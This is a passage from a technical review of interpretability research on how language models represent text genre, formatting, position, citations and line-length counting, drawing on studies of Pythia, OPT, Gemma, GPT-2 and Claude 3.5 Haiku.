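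The searches found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that are active almost only in one kind of text, such as Go code or documents from the US patent office. As the models grew, programming languages became easier to identify from a few neurons, while the ease of identifying parts of speech hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of a token's text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

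A high F1 score can be misleading. In one LaTeX result, a neuron for the titles of arXiv papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles.

For example, suppose a corpus has 2,000 tokens in paper titles, 3,000 in section titles and 995,000 elsewhere, and a neuron is active on both kinds of title and nothing else. If a researcher tests it on the 2,000 paper-title tokens and 2,000 random other tokens, only about six of the random ones will be in section titles, so the neuron's measured precision for paper titles will be 99.7%. In the whole corpus, though, paper titles make up 40% of its activations.

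This neuron is the best candidate for a header feature so far, since the public catalogues had no documented example. It is active on the words of a heading, so it doesn't only detect the command that introduces one. It is unclear whether it would also respond to a markdown header, which starts with a hash sign and has no braces.

### Genre or the commonest tokens

For the other two label sets, averaging activations over a whole stretch of text can make it impossible to tell whether a neuron responds to the genre or to a formatting marker common in it. Suppose that one neuron has an activation of 0.4 on every token of source code. Another has an activation of 5 on tokens that combine a bracket with a newline, which make up 8% of the code, and zero on everything else. Both average 0.4 on GitHub and close to zero on PubMed abstracts, so a probe that receives only the averages can't distinguish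 them, and both get near-perfect scores.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's activation across programming languages on a single token, the keyword `return`, which many languages share. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia-1B was active on `return` in Go but not in the other languages. The marker neuron in the made-up example would fail this test because its activation on the same token would be the same in every language.

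Still, this doesn't prove that the neuron represents Go as a whole. Because of attention, the activation on `return` could depend on a marker just before it, such as a tab. Go's standard formatter indents with tabs, while programmers in several of the other languages often use spaces. To check for this, the experimenter could create a matched pair by replacing the tabs in a Go file with spaces, which doesn't change the program's meaning, and see whether the neuron still activates on the same words.

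Other observations suggest that these neurons respond to the immediate text rather than the document's source. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, which are English sentences in the same file, whereas a neuron for "documents from GitHub" should stay active there. Conversely, the neuron for French also responds to French names in text that isn't French. Its response seems to depend partly on individual words, which is expected if the model has to infer the language from the tokens it receives.

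Ablation adds some causal evidence that the models use these neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues set one of them to zero, the model's predictions became worse in the matching kind of text and stayed almost the same elsewhere. A single neuron matters much less in a large model. Removing one raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured the loss over whole stretches of text, so it is unclear whether the loss rises on every token or mainly on a few common ones.

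The probe score alone is almost no evidence that a neuron separating GitHub from PubMed represents genre. The comparison of identical tokens makes it unlikely that the Go neuron is a pure token detector, and its inactivity in comments makes it unlikely to be a "GitHub" neuron. The remaining explanation is that it represents a local kind of text, though it could still rely on a few distinctive markers.

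### The same kind of test on sparse-autoencoder latents

Since the Pythia results in 2023, many researchers have moved from neurons to SAE latents. If latents match the model's own features better than neurons do, a probe on a few latents might also classify better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including one each for recognising C, Python and HTML.

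They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation at the text's last token differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The competing methods, which ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks, used the model's raw activations.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers imitated someone with several methods available. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having that option made test performance slightly worse overall. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when training data was scarce, when one class was rare or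 when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

Format is often spread over many tokens, so a probe on the last token alone may miss it. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. The share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the competing probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but fell to 8.7% when the competing probes were also given a good way to combine tokens.

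These are averages over tasks that mostly don't involve formatting, so a dictionary may still have a clean latent for Python. But a plain classifier on the raw activations can usually separate Python from other text at least as well as SAE latents can, so other evidence is needed to show that the model itself uses a latent as a unit.

One of the tasks shows how easily a formatting feature can be mistaken for a genre feature, in this case one for machine-written text. The probe had to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. A single latent, number 105150, reached an AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The latent seemed to be active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, although its automatic label was about statistical data and measurements.

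Kantamneni and colleagues then looked at how the texts ended. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end with a space. Since the probe used only the last token, a punctuation latent could separate the two fairly well. Ordinary logistic regression had learned the same accidental difference. When the researchers ran that classifier over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

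A difference in how two datasets store their text can look like a difference in style or authorship. The same could happen with GitHub and PubMed, and a better classifier wouldn't prevent it. Giving both classes the same endings, spacing and markup before training the probe fixes the problem.

### Position from the start of the input

Because position is a number, not a true-or-false label like programming language, a researcher needs a measure of how closely a unit's activation follows position.

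*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use ReLU, so each is either active or exactly zero. In the first half of the models, many neurons respond to particular tokens or short sequences of tokens (n-grams). The researchers counted a neuron as a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the times those tokens appeared. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors.

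One detector in the largest model responds to the word "title" in several spellings. It would be active in "she won the title" and inactive on most words of an actual title, the reverse of the heading neuron in Pythia. It also lowers the score of "title" as the next token. More than 80% of the token detectors have outputs that point away from the tokens that activate them, so looking only at the output of a detector for list dashes could suggest that it is unrelated to producing lists.

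Other OPT neurons respond to position. For these, Voita and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the position tells us about whether the neuron is active:

```
I = (1/T) Σₜ [ fₜ ln(fₜ/f) + (1 − fₜ) ln((1 − fₜ)/(1 − f)) ]
```

Here fₜ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position t, f is the average of fₜ over all positions, and T is 2,048, the length of the input. If a neuron is active in half of the texts at every position, I is zero. If it is always active in the first half of the input and never in the second, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers called a neuron positional if I was above 0.05.

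The measurements covered Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and code. A neuron with the same pattern of activation by position in all three is unlikely to be a genre feature. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons together cover the whole input, each active in its own ranges of positions. The position neurons in the larger models are less exact.

All of these positions are measured from the start of the input, so they have little to do with layout. Token 600 could be a list marker in one document and in the middle of a sentence in another. A feature that tracks layout would have to restart its count at some boundary inside the document.

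### Position in the sentence and paragraph

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found latents that do restart at such boundaries. They studied the residual stream of the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. They focused on dense latents (active on more than 10% of tokens) because many researchers had suspected that these were by-products of SAE training.

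They ran the model on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens each, about 5 million tokens in all. For every dense latent, they projected the residual stream at each token onto the latent's decoder direction:

```
z = x · d
```

where x is the residual-stream vector and d is the decoder direction. They used this projection instead of the latent's activation because a JumpReLU latent is zero below its threshold, while the direction might carry information about position there too.

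They then compared z with the number of tokens since the last full stop, since the last newline and since the beginning of the input. They used full stops and newlines as proxies for the starts of sentences and paragraphs. For each latent and each distance, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which measures how well the ranks of two sets of numbers agree, from −1 to 1.

Ranks are useful here because a position feature may not change in equal steps. Suppose the projections on five successive tokens after a newline are 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1.8. Their Pearson correlation with distance from the newline is about −0.92, but their rank correlation is exactly −1 because each projection is lower than the one before.

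Sun and colleagues classified a latent as a position latent if the absolute value of ρ was above 0.4. The sign doesn't matter, since one latent may be strongest at the start of a paragraph and another near the end, and dense latents often come in opposed pairs. This gave three groups:

| Latent type | Distance from | Where in the model | Example in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-tracking | last full stop | mainly before layer 10 | 4341 |
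| Paragraph-tracking | last newline | mainly before layer 10 | 8680 |
| Context-tracking | start of the input | throughout | 697 |

Context-tracking latents resemble the positional neurons in OPT. The other two types were new, as far as the researchers knew. Sun and colleagues argue that it makes sense for such latents to be dense, because every token has a position and predicting the full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the current token is.

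The cutoff of 0.4 is fairly loose. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of ranks that a straight-line fit to the other explains, which is only 16% at 0.4. A latent just above the cutoff could therefore owe most of its variation to something other than the distance it correlates with. Sun and colleagues say that the latents above the cutoff form clear groups of outliers, and they describe their cutoffs as reasonable choices for illustrating the classes.

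A more serious difficulty is that the sentence and paragraph measures are correlated, since a new paragraph usually begins a new sentence. Latents that correlated strongly with full stops tended to correlate strongly with newlines too.

A simple example shows how large this effect could be in regular text. If every sentence has ten tokens and every paragraph has two sentences, the distance from the last full stop runs from 0 to 9 and restarts, while the distance from the last newline runs from 0 to 19. The rank correlation between the two distances is 0.50, so a latent that perfectly tracked only the distance from the last full stop would pass the test for paragraph tracking. With three sentences per paragraph, the correlation falls to 0.33, below the cutoff. In a bulleted list with one sentence per item, the two distances are the same, so correlation cannot distinguish them.

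Some latents passed both tests. Sun and colleagues counted these as sentence latents when they charted the types by layer, so the chart may show too few paragraph latents. They also suggest that a dense latent may combine the two features, because training does little to make dense latents line up exactly with one of them. Latent 4341 may be an example, since it is active at the start of sentences but also strongly active on topic sentences, which often open a paragraph.

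A partial correlation would help to separate the two. It measures how well a latent follows one distance after removing what the other distance can explain. Suppose a latent's correlation is 0.8 with the distance from the last full stop and 0.45 with the distance from the last newline, and the two distances have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The 0.45 is enough to pass the paragraph test, but the partial correlation with the newline distance is only about 0.10, so nearly all of the apparent paragraph tracking came from sentences.

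### The inserted-newline check

A latent whose value depends on the distance from the last newline could simply be detecting newlines, with an activation that fades afterwards. To check this, Sun and colleagues added formatting newlines to a text and compared latent 8680's activation on the two versions. If the latent were responding only to newlines, its activation should have restarted after each added one. Instead, it stayed strong at the start of the real paragraphs and did not restart after the added newlines.

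Sun and colleagues conclude that the direction follows true paragraph breaks, and that distance from the last newline was only a proxy for what it represents. The check is evidence against the simplest marker interpretation, and against a position interpretation in which every newline starts a new count. It also makes latent 8680 a poor candidate for tracking line length, which requires a model to count characters from each line break.

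The evidence is one illustrated example, with no count of how many texts or latents behaved this way. The latent could also be detecting something simpler than a change of topic. If the added newlines fell in the middle of sentences, a latent that fires only on newlines after a full stop would ignore them. If they were single newlines and the real paragraphs had blank lines between them, a latent that fires only on blank lines would ignore them too.

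Two more edits would distinguish between these explanations. The first is to add a blank line after a full stop in the middle of a paragraph, where the topic continues. Latent 8680 would restart there if it tracked blank lines, but not if it tracked real paragraphs. The second is to delete the break between two paragraphs. If the latent still became strong at the start of the second paragraph, it would have to be relying on the words.

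We also don't know what the model does with these latents. Sun and colleagues ablated or steered some other kinds of dense latent, but for the position latents they have only correlations and the examples from layer 5. They suggest that the model uses sentence position to predict full stops, which would be easy to test. In ordinary text, a full stop usually becomes more likely as a sentence goes on. If removing the direction of latent 4341 weakened that rise, and removing a random direction of the same size did not, the model would have to be using that direction.

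## How a citation feature is computed

Top examples and correlations relate a feature to text, but they don't show which tokens the model used to compute the feature or how information about those tokens reached it. Researchers can recover part of this from the model's weights. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) did so for a citation feature in GPT-2 Small, and worked out what the feature responds to before reading any text that activates it.

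### What a transcoder is

The MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing how a citation feature is computed. Suppose a researcher has one SAE latent for surnames before an MLP layer and another for citations after it, and wants to know how the first affects the second. The effect passes through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of the input, so an answer for one text may not hold for another.

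A transcoder has nearly the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, with an encoder direction and a decoder direction for each of its units, usually called features. But instead of rebuilding its own input x, it has to produce the output that an MLP layer gives for x, so the loss becomes

```
L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x)
```

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. Dunefsky and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, with 24,576 features apiece.

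The input to a later transcoder is a sum of what the earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. A feature's encoder takes the dot product with that sum, which means each term can be considered separately. If an earlier feature has activation z and decoder direction d, and a later one has encoder direction e, then at the same token

```
contribution = z × (d · e)
```

The product d · e comes from the weights alone and is the same for every text, apart from a rescaling step that the method treats as a constant. Only z, the earlier feature's activation, depends on the text. If d · e is 0.5 and z is 4, the earlier feature contributes 2. When it is inactive, it contributes nothing, although the link remains in the weights.

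Information from earlier tokens arrives through attention heads. When a head moves information from token s to token t, the contribution is

```
contribution = A(t, s) × [(W_OVᵀ e) · x_s]
```

where x_s is the residual-stream vector at s, W_OV determines what the head copies, and A(t, s) is how strongly t attends to s. Dunefsky and colleagues take A from the model's run on that text and treat it as fixed. A trace can therefore show what a head brought from an earlier token, but not why the head attended to that token.

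To trace a feature on one text, a program calculates all the contributions to it, keeps the largest ones, and repeats the calculation for each of those. Many paths end at features in layer 0, which often respond to a single token. To identify that token, the researchers compare the feature's encoder direction with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and list the best matches. They call this list a de-embedding. For one layer 0 feature, the list was "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames.

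### Tracing feature 355 without reading the text

Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine features at random from the layer 8 transcoder and tried to interpret them using activations, weights and de-embeddings, without looking at the tokens of any text. Without this restriction, someone who knew that a feature was active on citations might search only for paths that fit citations, and might overlook a faulty method because its answers sounded right.

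Feature 355's activation exceeded 11 in only 11 of the first 12,800 texts. The analysts started with text 5701, where the activation at token 37 was 11.91, and drew four inferences from the trace.

1. **Token 37 is a semicolon.** Two layer 0 features contributed strongly at this token, and the de-embeddings of both were variants of a semicolon. A layer 6 feature also contributed, and its strongest links to layer 0 led to the same two features.
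2. **Token 36 is a year.** Attention brought in a contribution from a layer 0 feature whose best matches included 1973, 1971, 1967 and 1966.
3. **Token 31 is an opening bracket.** The layer 0 feature contributing from there had "(" as its best match.
4. **Token 35 is part of a surname.** The contribution came from a layer 6 feature. Its strongest links in the weights were to one layer 0 feature for endings such as "kowski" and another for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins.

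The analysts then traced a second text and again found a semicolon at the active token, a year just before it and an opening bracket seven tokens before the year. One attention head also brought information from 36 tokens before the semicolon, where the layer 0 features matched closing brackets and words such as "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The analysts concluded that feature 355 responds to semicolons in parenthetical citations before they read the texts. Text 5701 contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

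The trace had also picked out "P" at token 32 and "ck" at token 34, which is enough to line up the positions with the text:

| Position | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the trace | ( | P | – | ck | surname | year | ; |
| Text | ( | P | oe | ck | , | 1969 | ; |

Token 35 therefore appears to be the comma after the surname. The fourth inference was right about the information but one token off about its source. This can happen because a link in the weights shows only that surname features would activate the layer 6 feature if they were active at that token, and at a comma they probably weren't. More likely, attention had already carried the surname's information to the comma. This is consistent with one of the traced paths, which runs through a layer 0 attention head and matches pieces of surnames.

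The study was also less blind than the rule suggests. Layer 0 features can reveal much of a text, as "P" and "ck" did here. For seven of the nine features, the analysts did not allow themselves to check which layer 0 features were active, but feature 355 wasn't one of the seven. Across all nine, they counted five successes, two near-successes and two failures. In one failure, they concluded that a feature responded to biology as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. The citation hypothesis is based on two traced texts, and a hypothesis based on so few can easily be too narrow.

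### The comma check

Many of the texts that activate feature 355 most strongly have a comma before the year, but no comma feature appeared in the trace. To check whether the comma matters, Dunefsky and colleagues ran two short prompts that differ only in that character, once on the original model and once with transcoders in place of all the earlier MLP layers.

| Prompt | Original model | Earlier MLPs replaced by transcoders |
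|---|---|---|
| "(Leisman, 1976;" | 12.484 | 4.855 |
| "(Leisman 1976;" | 12.13 | 4.906 |

In the original model, removing the comma lowers the activation by less than 3%, so the feature doesn't need a comma between name and year, at least for this name and year. This also suggests that information about the surname doesn't have to pass through a comma, although it seemed to in text 5701.

Both prompts are fragments with no academic prose around them, yet the feature's activation on each exceeds a level that only 11 of 12,800 texts reached. The feature can therefore be strongly active without surrounding scholarly text, though such text may increase the activation, as the words "Neuroscience" and "Springer" in the second trace suggest.

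When transcoders replace the MLPs (right-hand column), the activation falls to about 40% of its original value, so the transcoders lose much of what activates the feature. The comma still makes little difference, but the transcoders weaken other distinctions. For example, another of the nine features had an activation of 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball", but with transcoders the values were 16.45 and 9.00.

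### Citation form or scholarly writing

The two Leisman prompts both have an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, so they can't show which of these the feature depends on. The obvious next step is to change these elements one at a time, across many names and years.

The description "author and year in brackets" seems too narrow for some of the top texts. One contains "Res. 15, 241–247; 1978)", where the semicolon follows a page range. Another contains "aythamah , 2382; Tahdhīb al-", apparently a reference to a numbered passage in an Arabic work. Both look like references, but neither has an author followed by a year. However, a number comes directly before the semicolon in every top text that Dunefsky and colleagues quote, so the feature might need little more than a number and a semicolon to activate.

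Five inputs would separate these possibilities. The model reads from left to right, so only the text up to the semicolon matters.

| Text up to the semicolon | Author–year form | Any reference | Scholarly prose | Number, then semicolon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film magazine, on James Bond actors: "(Connery, 1962;" | active | silent | silent | active |
| Neuroscience paper: "[12;" | silent | active | active | active |
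| Court opinion: "347 U.S. 483 (1954);" | silent | active | silent | silent |
| Neuroscience paper: "the lesions healed;" | silent | silent | active | silent |
| Stock list: "screws, 4350;" | silent | silent | silent | active |

The film magazine is the most useful case for separating form from genre, because its bracket looks like a citation but isn't one. The sentence before it has to make the subject clear, since "(Connery, 1962;" could otherwise cite a scholar called Connery. The result could also be mixed. An activation of 12 in a paper and 7 in the magazine, for example, would mean that the form activates the feature and the genre strengthens it.

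### Other formats and newer ways of tracing

Bricken and colleagues call units like this token-in-context features, because they respond to one token in one kind of setting. One of their dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. They point out that MLP layers are well suited to combining evidence from several tokens, which a feature for citation semicolons must do. If semicolons in GPT-2 are split among features the way "the" is in that dictionary, feature 355 is one of many semicolon features, and others may respond to semicolons in program code or in ordinary sentences.

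Feature 355 is the only citation feature among the nine, so we can't tell from this study whether GPT-2 has separate features for bracketed numbers, LaTeX's `\cite` command, footnotes and legal citations. The evidence for other formats is thinner. For LaTeX, it consists of the Pythia neurons for titles and other marked-up text, and a dollar-sign latent described in the forum post *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. Deleting an earlier ")$" lowered that latent's activation on the final dollar sign from 5 to 3.5, so it depends on nearby markup, unlike feature 355 with its comma. For URLs, Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron that responds to parts of web addresses, but also to base64, code and HTML labels.

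Newer tools could improve the trace of feature 355. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that calculates what each transcoder misses and keeps it in the graph as a separate error node, which would help to show where the missing 60% of the activation enters. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid the transcoders' approximation by tracing the model's own neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement task. The number may be different for citing, which is a much less regular task.

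De-embeddings are less useful past the early layers of larger models. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the encoder directions of SAE latents with token vectors throughout Llama-3.1-8B. Many latents in the first layers matched a coherent group of tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. This supports the longer method used by Dunefsky and colleagues, who traced a layer 8 feature back to layer 0 and read the tokens there.

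Automated tools tend not to use the blind protocol. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model labels each traced feature from its most strongly activating tokens, producing labels such as "identifying JSON syntax". The graph therefore has the weaknesses that come from relying on top examples.

### Whether the cited source exists

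In the traced paths for feature 355, the surname features match surnames in general and the year features match years. Nothing in these paths depends on whether Poeck published anything in 1969, so an invented citation in the same form should activate feature 355 about as strongly. Dunefsky and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be easy to test by replacing real names with made-up ones.

Models often produce correctly formatted references that contain false information. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan et al., 2026) compares 108,000 references that nine models gave for 50 computer science topics with bibliographic records. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave the correct title in 40.2% of references and the correct authors in 13.1%. Overall, 8.0% of its references were correct, and no other model did better.

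The prompts named eight citation styles, including APA, Chicago and IEEE, and style had no measurable effect on the errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had to return every reference as JSON with the same five fields and never had to write the brackets and commas that differ between styles.

Chen and colleagues also looked for internal signs of error in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained separate linear probes to detect wrong titles, authors, venues, years and DOIs (the identifiers of published papers). Each probe worked well on its own field, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92, but was close to guessing on the others, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.59. So these probes didn't find a general signal that a source is false. Some may rely on surface cues, since the probe for years worked best at layer 2, where the model has done very little processing.

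Next, they selected between 30 and 224 neurons per field whose activity correlated with errors. Setting the title neurons to zero raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain amounts to six or seven titles. For years and venues, zeroing the selected neurons slightly lowered accuracy.

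The choice of neurons may also be partly arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B that a similar method had selected as predictors of false statements. Nineteen were strongly correlated with other units, which could have predicted the errors too.

Amplifying the title neurons fourfold had a much larger effect. Title accuracy fell to 4.7%, and no author list was correct. Yet 99% of the outputs across the amplification runs were still valid JSON with the required fields, so the model could still format a reference when almost all of its content was wrong.

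## How a model counts characters to the end of a line

Predicting where a line ends takes a longer calculation than the citation feature in GPT-2, which depends mainly on a few tokens just before the semicolon. Emails, court rulings, scanned articles and source code often wrap at a fixed width. To predict the next newline in such text, a model must track how many characters are already on the line. The input doesn't include the length of each token or the line width, so the model has to infer both.

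In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out most of how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to the end of a line. They traced the count from the token embeddings to the predicted newline and changed it along the way to see what happened.

### The task and one line of text

The researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it so that each line ended at the last word boundary within k characters. They used 28 values of k, from 15 to 150. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

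Their main example is wrapped at 50 characters. The first line has 49 characters, the second has 47, and the third begins "element with atomic number 13, also called". The obvious next word is "aluminum". Assuming that each word is one token with the space before it, the count for the third line goes like this:

| Token | element | ␣with | ␣atomic | ␣number | ␣13 | , | ␣also | ␣called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
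| Length | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Characters so far | 7 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 29 | 30 | 35 | 42 |

Eight characters remain, and "␣aluminum" needs nine, so the correct next token is a newline. In a second version of the prompt, shown in the archival edition of the paper (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin", which fits and brings the line to 46 characters. Predicting the next token correctly therefore requires identifying the element as well as counting characters.

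The line width limit could be anything from 49 to 52 characters, because the first line has 49 and adding "␣the" would have made it too long. The second line doesn't narrow this range. If the limit were 51 or 52, "aluminum" would fit. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79, which seems reasonable given the two lines, although Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model handles this uncertainty.

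### From token lengths to a count

The calculation starts with the embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The researchers averaged the embeddings for each token length, from 1 to 14 characters, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first three directions contained 70% of the variance, and the averages formed a circle with a wave in the third direction. So the embeddings contain information about length, even though the model receives only token numbers.

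Some attention heads in layer 0 turn these lengths into a rough character count. For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends only to the previous newline. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, so the attention remaining on the newline indicates how many tokens ago the line began. The head in effect multiplies an estimate of that number by about four characters per token, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

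One of these heads, L0H1, attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and then to the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it pushes the estimate towards 4 × 4 = 16 characters. When the newline is out of range, it pushes the estimate higher, to as much as (4 + 8) × 4 = 48. In the example, "called" is the eighth token. Assuming four characters per token would give a count of 32, but the tokens in this line average 5.25 characters and the true count is 42, so the correction for token length matters.

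A single head can give only a coarse estimate, so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different cutoffs. Together, the five main heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, meaning that their prediction accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count. With 11 heads from the first two layers, R² rises to 0.97. Classifiers trained on the residual stream after layer 1 still had a root mean squared error of 5 characters, more than enough to get "aluminum" wrong. The representation continues to sharpen in later layers.

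### Ten latents along one curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a curve rather than a single direction. Capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions, and in the first three the curve looks like a helix.

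The researchers call this curve a manifold. It is one-dimensional because a single number, the count, determines a token's position on it. The extra dimensions give the curve room to bend. If the counts lay on a straight line, spacing them far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise would make the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale their vectors, which removes most differences in length. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid these problems but use 150 dimensions.

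The sparse dictionary in this study is a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million latents follow the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and get wider further along the line. At most counts two latents are active, and the ten together reconstruct the whole curve closely. On "called", the active latents have ranges of roughly 35–55 and 45–65. The count there is 42, which is below the second range, so the ranges are approximate. The researchers compare the latents to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is in a particular place.

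These latents would be easy to miss with the method used to find the position latents in Gemma 2, which was to search for a rank correlation with distance from the last newline. A latent whose activation peaks halfway along the line and falls evenly on both sides has zero rank correlation with that distance. Gurnee and colleagues instead averaged each latent's activation at every count and looked for smooth curves with large differences between counts.

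Crosscoders of different sizes contained latents with very similar ranges, so the division into ten doesn't seem arbitrary. But there was some feature splitting, with three latents covering roughly the range from 20 to 45 characters. One is active at any line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active on lines that are about to end.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers removed its main directions from one early layer. This had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline. They also changed the count directly. At the last two tokens of the example, in three early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count c. At "called", this gives

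```
a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c
```

where a is the activation and μ_c is the average activation at count c. Making the change in only the six dimensions was enough to alter the model's line breaking. The text, and with it the genre and every marker, stayed the same. This is stronger evidence for the position reading than any of the correlations in Gemma 2, because the researchers changed the position and nothing else.

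### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the line width at the newline tokens, where a separate family of latents responds to the length of the line that has just ended. Some of the same attention heads compute both this length and the running character count. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

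An attention head compares two tokens by turning the vector of the current token into a query and the vector of an earlier token into a key. It attends more strongly to the earlier token when the query and key point in similar directions. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads attend to the previous newline when the current line is almost full.

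A simplified version on a circle shows why this requires a curve. Suppose that the model places every number n, whether a count or a width, at the angle 2πn/200, and that the head rotates the count forward by 8. For a count i and a width k, the match is then

```
score = cos(2π(i + 8 − k)/200)
```

With a width of 50, the score peaks at 1 when the count is 42, shortly before the end of the line. It is 0.97 at 50 and 0.77 at 20. If the model stored both numbers on straight lines, the score would depend on their product, which would keep rising past the end of the line, from 2,100 at a count of 42 to 3,000 at 60. The circle gives a very broad peak, and a narrower one requires a curve with more bends, which needs more dimensions.

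The real heads behave much like this. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths match best when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues report that after a boundary head's weights transform these directions, the similarity is close to 1 and the best match is a width slightly larger than the count. The weights of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

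A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Another head's output varies most between 10 and 20 characters, and a third's between 5 and 15, so the sum of their outputs is different at every distance. Two dimensions contain 92% of this sum's variance. Again, removing those dimensions had a large effect only before newlines. Changing the remaining space represented in them changed the probability of a newline in the example.

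### Whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, some latents respond to the approaching end of the line, whatever the next word is. Later layers combine this signal with a prediction of the next word. In the trace for the example, the most influential latent is active when the next word would make the line too long. It raises the score of the newline and lowers that of "aluminum". This latent's two largest inputs are a latent that promotes "aluminum" and one that responds to the approaching end of the line. Other latents suppress the newline when the next word only just fits.

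Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next token lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. This makes the decision simple, because a flat boundary can separate the combinations that fit from those that don't. If i is the remaining space and j is the length of the next token, then

```
aluminum:  i − j = 8 − 9 = −1   newline
tin:       i − j = 8 − 4 = +4   the word
```

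On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91. Some errors occur because the model predicts a different word from the one that follows.

The model doesn't seem to compare the remaining space with every possible next word and give the newline the combined probability of the words that don't fit. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a prompt, the predictions at what had been the end of a line were quite different, which this mechanism wouldn't explain. They leave open what happens when the next word consists of several tokens, since the length of the next token alone isn't then enough to tell whether the word fits.

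### Inserted characters that disrupt the count

Some of the heads that attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string `@@` in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. This string introduces a block of changes, and code can follow it on the same line, so it may make sense to start counting characters there.

The researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then split their attention between `@@` and the previous newline, and the newline prediction broke down. The same string also affected the model's answers to direct questions comparing the lengths of two pieces of text.

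To see whether any odd characters would do this, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. The few strings with a large effect mostly come from code or act as delimiters, including `>>`, `}}`, `||` and a pair of backticks. Many of these also drew attention away from the newline.

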